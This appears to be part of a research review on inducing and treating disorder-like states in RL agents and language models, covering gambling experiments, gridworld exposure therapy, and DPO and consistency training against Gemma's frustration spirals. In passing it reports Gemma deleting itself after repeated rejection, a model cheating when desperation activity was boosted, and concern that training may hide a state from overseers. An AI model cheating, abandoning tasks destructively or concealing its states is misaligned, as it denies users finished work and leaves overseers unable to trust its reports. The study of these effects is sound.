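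Lee and colleagues also tested imitation directly by putting an example game in the prompt, with either a cautious player or one who kept raising the bets. The reckless example led to clearly more bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rate rose from 21% to 52%. From this they infer that imitation explains little of the effect. But the test only measures copying from the prompt, not how much the models drew on the text about gamblers in their training data.

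Changing a model's internal activity directly avoids part of this problem. In two open models, Lee and colleagues found the difference in internal activity between bold and cautious bets. Adding this pattern made the models bet a larger share of their money, and removing it made them bet a smaller share. The prompt stayed the same, so it can't explain the change in betting. This gives experimenters a way to control bet size, but it doesn't show that anything similar happens in a person with a gambling disorder.

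Researchers could also give other models the rules for picking one bet and for picking a new bet each round, and have them predict how often Llama would go bankrupt under each. If the predictions missed the jump from 5% to 85%, imitation of human writing about gamblers would be a less convincing explanation for the jump.

### Language models as experimental systems

There are strong practical reasons to experiment on language models. Researchers can repeat a test under identical conditions as often as they like, and Euronews (2026) reports that they can run tests that would be impossible or unethical in people or animals. Wekenborg told Nautilus that new therapies might one day have to work on language models before anyone tried them on patients. Animal research offers a comparison: scientists can disable a gene in a mouse and study something that looks like part of a personality disorder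 without claiming that the mouse has the disorder.

*Objective quantification of mood states using large language models* (2025) makes a related case, based on the striking similarity between how models and people report mental states. But a good predictor of human text would also produce similar reports. Schulz and Scheuber therefore suggest treating a therapy trial on a language model as a forecast of how patients will respond. Researchers can check the forecast against trials in people, and it can be useful even if the model has no state to treat. An unchecked forecast could mislead them, for example by repeating the literature's mistakes about which therapies work.

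To model the disorder itself, a test needs to leave the machine less to imitate. It should induce the state through what happens to the machine, without describing that state in the input. It should also measure something people seldom write about, such as how fast a network learns from further training.

Gemma's spirals meet part of this standard. The rejections that triggered them had almost no effect on models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, so a forecast based on the conversation alone could not be right for both groups of models. But Gemma's post-training may have strengthened a despairing character learned from human text, which would also explain the difference. For states that come from rewards, Schulz and Scheuber suggest repeating the training on a network that has never learned from language and so has no such character to strengthen.

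## Which treatments and training changes help?

According to Schulz and Scheuber, two psychiatric treatments have direct counterparts in training. One is exposure, in which the agent encounters what it has learned to avoid and the expected bad outcome does not follow. The other changes how outcomes depend on the agent's actions. Drugs have no counterpart in a machine. A relaxation text can lower a language model's anxiety score, but the model may only be producing the kind of answers that usually follow such a text.

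Treatment results can also help show what kind of state an agent is in. Schulz and Scheuber recall that in 1958 Connell described 42 patients with amphetamine psychosis that looked just like paranoid schizophrenia. Snyder later argued that the drug-induced state was a model of the illness because the same medicines relieved both. A shared response to treatment is not proof by itself, since rival theories of a disorder may predict the same response.

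### Removing the cause

Prasad continued training the most severely affected agents for each of the seven disorders, in two groups with five agents per disorder in each. One group kept the altered reward or discount factor, and Prasad restored the normal setting for the other. Prasad also gave an exposure treatment to additional anxious and post-traumatic agents.

| Disorder | Measure | Cause kept | Cause removed | After exposure |
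|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Episodes ending in death | 53% | 0% | Not tried |
| Compulsive checking | Checking rate | 23% | 0% | Not tried |
| Addiction | Time on the drug tile | 68% | 0% | Not tried |
| Depression | Share of actions that were steps forward | 0% | 20% | Not tried |
| Impulsivity | Choice of the larger, later reward | 11% | 0% | Not tried |
| Anxiety | Choice of the valuable, risky goal | 0% | 20% | 93% |
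| Post-traumatic stress | Use of the short route | 0% | 20% | 90% |

Mania, checking and addiction disappeared completely. An agent that kept returning to its checkpoint immediately learned that the visits no longer earned a reward, and it could still reach the goal. Removing the reward for checking has no obvious human equivalent, because a therapist cannot switch off the relief a patient gets from checking a lock. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often receive exposure with response prevention, which Prasad's checking agents did not need.

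The impulsive agents kept taking the smaller, nearer reward even after Prasad restored their discount factor. Because that reward was reliable, they had no incentive to go past it and learn the value of the larger, more distant one.

Prasad describes the depressed agents' recovery as partial, which may overstate it. The agents had three possible actions (turn left, turn right and step forward), so an agent choosing at random would step forward a third of the time. The depressed agents did so 20% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary agents in one of the grids. Training also gave all the agents a small incentive to vary their actions. That incentive alone could have made a motionless agent move a little, without it learning that there was a goal worth reaching.

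The 20% figure for anxiety has a margin of error of 39 percentage points, which is what five agents would produce if one always chose the risky goal and the other four never did. The figures for post-traumatic stress fit the same pattern. Removing the cause therefore seems to have cured one agent in five and had no effect on the rest.

### Exposure with response prevention

In people, exposure with response prevention stops patients from avoiding a feared situation so that they face it and learn from it. Prasad penalised the safe route instead of blocking it, and gradually reduced the penalty to zero during training. Prasad then tested the agents in the original world, without the penalty, and the results were consistent with full recovery in 14 of 15 anxious agents and 9 of 10 post-traumatic ones.

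Prasad had first tried a bonus for reaching the feared route, but it failed. To see why, suppose a simple agent stores a value for each route. The safe route pays 0.15 and the feared route pays 1, but the agent estimates the feared route at 0, so it always takes the safe route. A bonus of 0.5 on the feared route changes nothing, because the agent never goes there to collect it.

A penalty of 0.5 on the safe route takes effect on the agent's next trip, lowering the reward to −0.35. With a learning rate of 0.1, four such trips lower the estimate for the safe route from 0.15 to about −0.02. The feared route now has the higher estimate, so the agent tries it and receives a reward of 1. After two trips, its estimate for the feared route is 0.19, which exceeds the safe route's reward of 0.15 without the penalty. The penalty can then fade without the agent returning to the safe route.

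The penalty has to be large enough to make the safe route look worse than the feared one. If the agent had estimated the feared route at −0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would never have made it switch, because the safe route would still have looked better at −0.35. Prasad chose a coefficient of 0.5 after a short search.

The same reasoning applies to Prasad's agents, although they adjust the probabilities of their actions as well as estimating values. Each penalised trip earns less reward than the agent expected, so training makes that trip less likely.

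After exposure, agents chose the risky goal more often than ordinary agents that had never been punished, which chose it only 73% of the time. Some ordinary agents had presumably settled for the safe goal after bad luck early in training, and a penalty on the safe route would correct their caution too. Giving ordinary agents the same treatment would show how much of the effect depends on the earlier punishment. Prasad also reports no test of whether treated agents relapse, for example after a few deaths in the lava once treatment has ended.

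### Would wider exploration have done as well?

Prasad did not try exploration alone as a treatment. While the cause was absent, the agents already had an incentive to explore that was three times the common default, and most of the anxious ones still avoided the corridor. A stronger incentive might have worked.

Whether random exploration would overcome the avoidance depends on where the agent prefers to turn back. An agent that picks one of the three actions at random on a tenth of its turns will take any particular action against its own preference about once in 30 turns. If it prefers to turn back only at the entrance to the corridor, it will soon discover that the corridor is safe. If it prefers to turn back at each of four squares, it will get through about once in 810,000 attempts.

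A novelty bonus could work better, because the agent would collect a little of it on each unfamiliar square without having to reach the end first. Prasad trained agents with such a bonus from the start, and they chose the risky goal every time. But those agents had never been avoidant, so the result is more about prevention than cure. A fair comparison would take the severe agents, remove the cause, and give some of them the novelty bonus and others the fading penalty for the same number of steps.

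### Early experience of control

The dogs that learned to escape shocks before receiving inescapable ones did not become helpless, and rats that could control shocks in adolescence were still protected as adults. The closest equivalent in agent training is a curriculum that starts with tasks the agent can solve.

Developers already use such curricula to restore a missing learning signal. But the experiments with hints and easier problems measured whether the model learned the hard tasks, not whether early success made it more resilient to later failures it could not prevent.

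Early success should protect an agent that treats it as evidence about new tasks. Take the earlier example of a task worth 1 point, with each attempt costing 0.05. An agent with no relevant history should stop after about 18 failures. An agent that brings eight earlier successes to the task estimates its chance of success after n failures as

9 / (n + 10)

This estimate does not fall to 0.05 until the 170th failure. The history that keeps the agent from giving up too soon also makes it slow to stop when the new task is impossible. It then loses 8.5 points before stopping, compared with 0.9 for the agent without that history.

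Past success gives much less protection to a learner that only keeps a running estimate. After a long run of success, the agent pressed the broken button sixteen times without success before it stopped, and by then its estimate no longer reflected the earlier success.

Schulz comes closest to testing early control in a language model. The model learned faster after having control, but this may have come mostly from practice. The experiment also didn't test whether early control protects a model that later loses it, because no copy of the model had control and then lost it.

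All of Schulz's copies had learned the winning answer from worked examples before the yoked phase began. If early success protects a model, that could be one reason the yoked copies were harmed so little. To test this, an experimenter could give one copy control over its rewards and give a second copy the same rewards regardless of its answers, then give both a long period of uncontrollable rewards and test them on a new task.

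### Behavioural activation

Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression in which patients plan worthwhile activities and do them whatever their mood. Trials have found it about as effective as cognitive behavioural therapy. The idea is that motivation follows action, once the activities start to bring rewards again. Experimenters did something similar when they dragged helpless dogs over the barrier.

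For a trained agent, the counterpart is to make it act even though its policy favours doing nothing. This could help most where trying has become rare. The policy-gradient agent that tried once in a thousand turns needed about a hundred successes to recover, which would have taken about 13,000 turns if it were left to itself. If a developer made it try on every turn, it could get the same successes in about a hundred turns.

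Many training programs shrink the update for an action that the policy would rarely have chosen itself. This correction keeps learning accurate when the data don't come from the policy, but here it would cancel most of that benefit.

Activation should also fail for an agent that is anhedonic rather than helpless, because each forced press would confirm that pressing is not worth it. The developer would have to restore the size of the reward first.

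There is little direct evidence on treatments. Shahid's forced moves are the closest attempt at one, but it is doubtful that they caused the recovery. Prasad's motionless agents would be good subjects for testing treatments, since they stayed mostly still even after the penalty on movement was removed. Prasad gave them no further treatment, but researchers could start them one step from the goal and move the starting point farther away as they succeed, or briefly penalise standing still.

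### Preference training for Gemma

Gemma's spirals start afresh in each conversation, so the lasting problem to treat is the tendency in its weights. *Gemma Needs Help* first tried reassurance in the prompt. The researchers told Gemma that it was naturally calm, and added to each rejection that either finding a solution or proving the puzzle impossible would count as a win. In three-turn conversations, average frustration fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still showed high frustration.

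They then removed the reassurance from these conversations and used the calm replies as training data. In one experiment, training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary examples, did not reduce its frustration. A second set of replies, which Gemma had written as an enthusiastic puzzle teacher, made the frustration slightly worse.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) worked much better. It trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Here the researchers paired 280 frustrated replies to number puzzles with calm replies to the same puzzles. For each pair, training increases

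σ(β × [change in log π(calm) − change in log π(frustrated)])

where π is the probability the model gives to a reply, each change is measured from the original model, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β was 0.1. At the start both changes are zero and the result is 0.5. If the calm reply's log-probability rises by 10 and the frustrated reply's falls by 10, the result is σ(2), or 0.88. Imitation rewards only the first of these changes, whereas DPO also rewards making the frustrated reply less likely.

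After one pass through the 280 pairs, high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3% on average across the tests. The training used only puzzles, but these replies also became rarer on questions of fact, ordinary user requests and hostile rejections. Training on mostly mild frustration also reduced severe frustration. Two-thirds of the rejected replies in the pairs had scored 3 out of 10 for frustration, and only eight had scored 7 or more.

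When another model tried for up to 20 turns to provoke negative emotion, the trained Gemma showed about as much of it as Llama 70B and Qwen 32B did. Its scores in mathematics, science and reasoning did not fall. But the trained model still could not reliably recover once a negative spiral had started.

The researchers suspect that imitation failed because it made Gemma wordier, which left more room for emotional remarks. On one set of puzzles, its replies averaged 447 words before training, 836 after the first kind of imitation training, 1,074 after the second, and 433 after DPO.

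Another possible reason is that the imitation examples came only from conversations in which Gemma had stayed calm throughout, so they never showed a calm reply following a frustrated one. A second research project trained on calm replies of this kind.

### Consistency training

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains something that would otherwise change its response. In *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah applied it to repeated rejection. Shah collected 1,868 highly frustrated replies that Gemma had written in long conversations and replaced each with a calm one, leaving the preceding conversation and its rejections unchanged. The calm reply was usually the one Gemma gave when asked the same question in a new conversation.

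Total frustration over 20 turns of rejection fell by 86%. Gemma used the command to delete itself in 0% of conversations on mathematics puzzles, down from 49%, and in 1.6% of those on ordinary requests, down from 36%. A comparison model trained only on ordinary instructions became somewhat less frustrated but still used the command, so extra training alone does not explain the whole effect.

Like the earlier attempt that failed, this method trains Gemma to imitate calm replies. It used more examples, much longer conversations and a lower learning rate, and any of these could explain the different result. But the new examples also showed Gemma what to do after things had already gone wrong, which the earlier ones did not. The first failure therefore doesn't show that calm examples cannot work.

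Shah had also tried changing only the conversation. Rewriting Gemma's earlier replies as positive self-talk, with challenges described as great opportunities, worked no better than rewriting them to sound calm. Sometimes Gemma seemed to detect the mismatch and generated replies questioning why the user kept calling it wrong if it had been calm all along.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with three others that match a model's internal activity instead of its words. One matches the signals passed between layers, another the activity inside each layer, and the third the pattern of attention, which determines what earlier text each word draws on. Training on words again cut frustration to near zero. All three internal methods raised high distress above its original level, and Gemma deleted itself at least as often as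 before.

Training on internal activity failed, even though it might be expected to reach the source of the distress more directly. This may be because these methods compare activity only on text that both versions of a prompt share. In a conversation full of rejections, the shared text is mainly the original question, and the distress arises after it.

### Calm, or calmly stuck?

A low frustration score does not show that a model deals with failure well. In Shah's example, the user has rejected 13 answers to a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. The original Gemma announces that its core functionality is compromised and deletes itself. The trained model responds as if the user had not objected and works out that the ball costs 5 cents.

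Ignoring the user is harmless in this case because the answer is right. But the model was trained to reply as if the question were new, whether or not the rejections were justified. If its first answer was wrong, a model trained this way could repeat that answer in the same pleasant tone at every turn, which would be a rumination-like loop without the distress.

The puzzles in the original experiments had no solution, so the results could not show whether preference training helped Gemma find one. Benchmark scores do not show this either, because the model does not face a series of rejections before those tests. Researchers still need to measure how often a treated model changes its approach after a justified rejection, and whether it then solves a task that an untreated copy would abandon.

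Consistency training had mixed effects on how Gemma handled other kinds of pressure. Misleading arguments in the prompt swayed it 14.4 percentage points more often, and distracting facts 3.6 points more often, but it got better at resisting flattery-like agreement on another test. It also refused 87% of harmful requests in a jailbreak test, up from 49%. Shah reports no matching test on harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of that gain could come from Gemma refusing more requests in general.

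### Has the state gone, or only the words?

Soligo and colleagues warn that training against emotional language could hide a state without removing it. A model might stop expressing anger at a user while something like anger still affected its behavior, and developers would lose a warning sign. The researchers are most worried about training on a model's written reasoning, which is often the best evidence of why it acts as it does. They would prefer developers to prevent emotional instability earlier in post-training.

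To look for a hidden emotional state, researchers first restricted preference training to some of Gemma's 62 layers. Training only the last 20 did not reduce frustration much, while training a few around the middle worked almost as well as training all 62. If Gemma had only learned to suppress expressions of frustration just before output, we would expect training the last layers to be enough. However, a network may also set the tone of a reply in its middle layers, so this result does not prove that Gemma had an emotional state to remove.

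Second, they measured how strongly Gemma's internal activity leaned towards about 1,200 emotion words partway through its processing. They ran the same frustrated conversations through the original and trained models, so differences in the text could not affect the result. Across 12 conversations, scores for negative emotion words peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above their usual level in the original model, but only 0.5 in the trained one. The trained model's scores were already lower just before the first emotional phrase.

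This is the best evidence that the training did more than change Gemma's wording. But the measure tracks Gemma's readiness to produce emotion words, and preference training had penalised replies containing them. The measure would miss a state that influenced Gemma's choices without making it readier to produce those words. The researchers acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect by checking only the sentiment of the text.

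A model's reports can differ from what is happening inside it, and training can change those reports without making them track its internal state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, researchers added a pain-related pattern to a Qwen model's activity. A simple classifier could distinguish this pattern from one for sadness with 98% to 99% accuracy, but the model never named pain. The researchers repeated the test after adding weights that others had trained to stop the model denying feelings. Under one wording of the question, the model then reported a pattern with no emotional character in at least 90% of trials, up from 0%. It also did so in the sham condition, and it still never named pain.

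Researchers can also test a model's behaviour, rather than relying on what it writes. In one experiment, a model began to cheat once researchers strengthened its internal activity associated with desperation. Discussing this experiment, the Luo Lab at Stanford suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models. For Gemma, that would mean giving the original and trained versions impossible tasks with a tempting shortcut. If the trained version wrote calmly but cheated as often as the original, its calm would be superficial.

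### When a treatment does harm

Making an agent less cautious helps only where its caution was unwarranted. The novelty bonus that led Prasad's agents to the better goal also led them into lava in other environments. In a narrow passage where ordinary agents always succeeded, agents with the bonus finished 6% of episodes, and in a larger lava grid they finished none.

Exposure carries the same risk if the danger comes back. Suppose a treated agent values the risky route at 1 and the safe one at 0.15, and the risky route then becomes deadly, so that every trip kills the agent and gives no reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent would die about 18 times before it changed routes, while the untreated agent would not die at all. Exposure therapy assumes that the feared thing is safe, so a developer who uses it on an agent has to know that it is.

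For language models, the matching danger is an agent that keeps trying when it should give up. Rewarding every further attempt would make workarounds like Claude's on real websites more likely. Training should therefore include tasks where the right response to repeated failure is to stop and say so, and reward the model for doing that.
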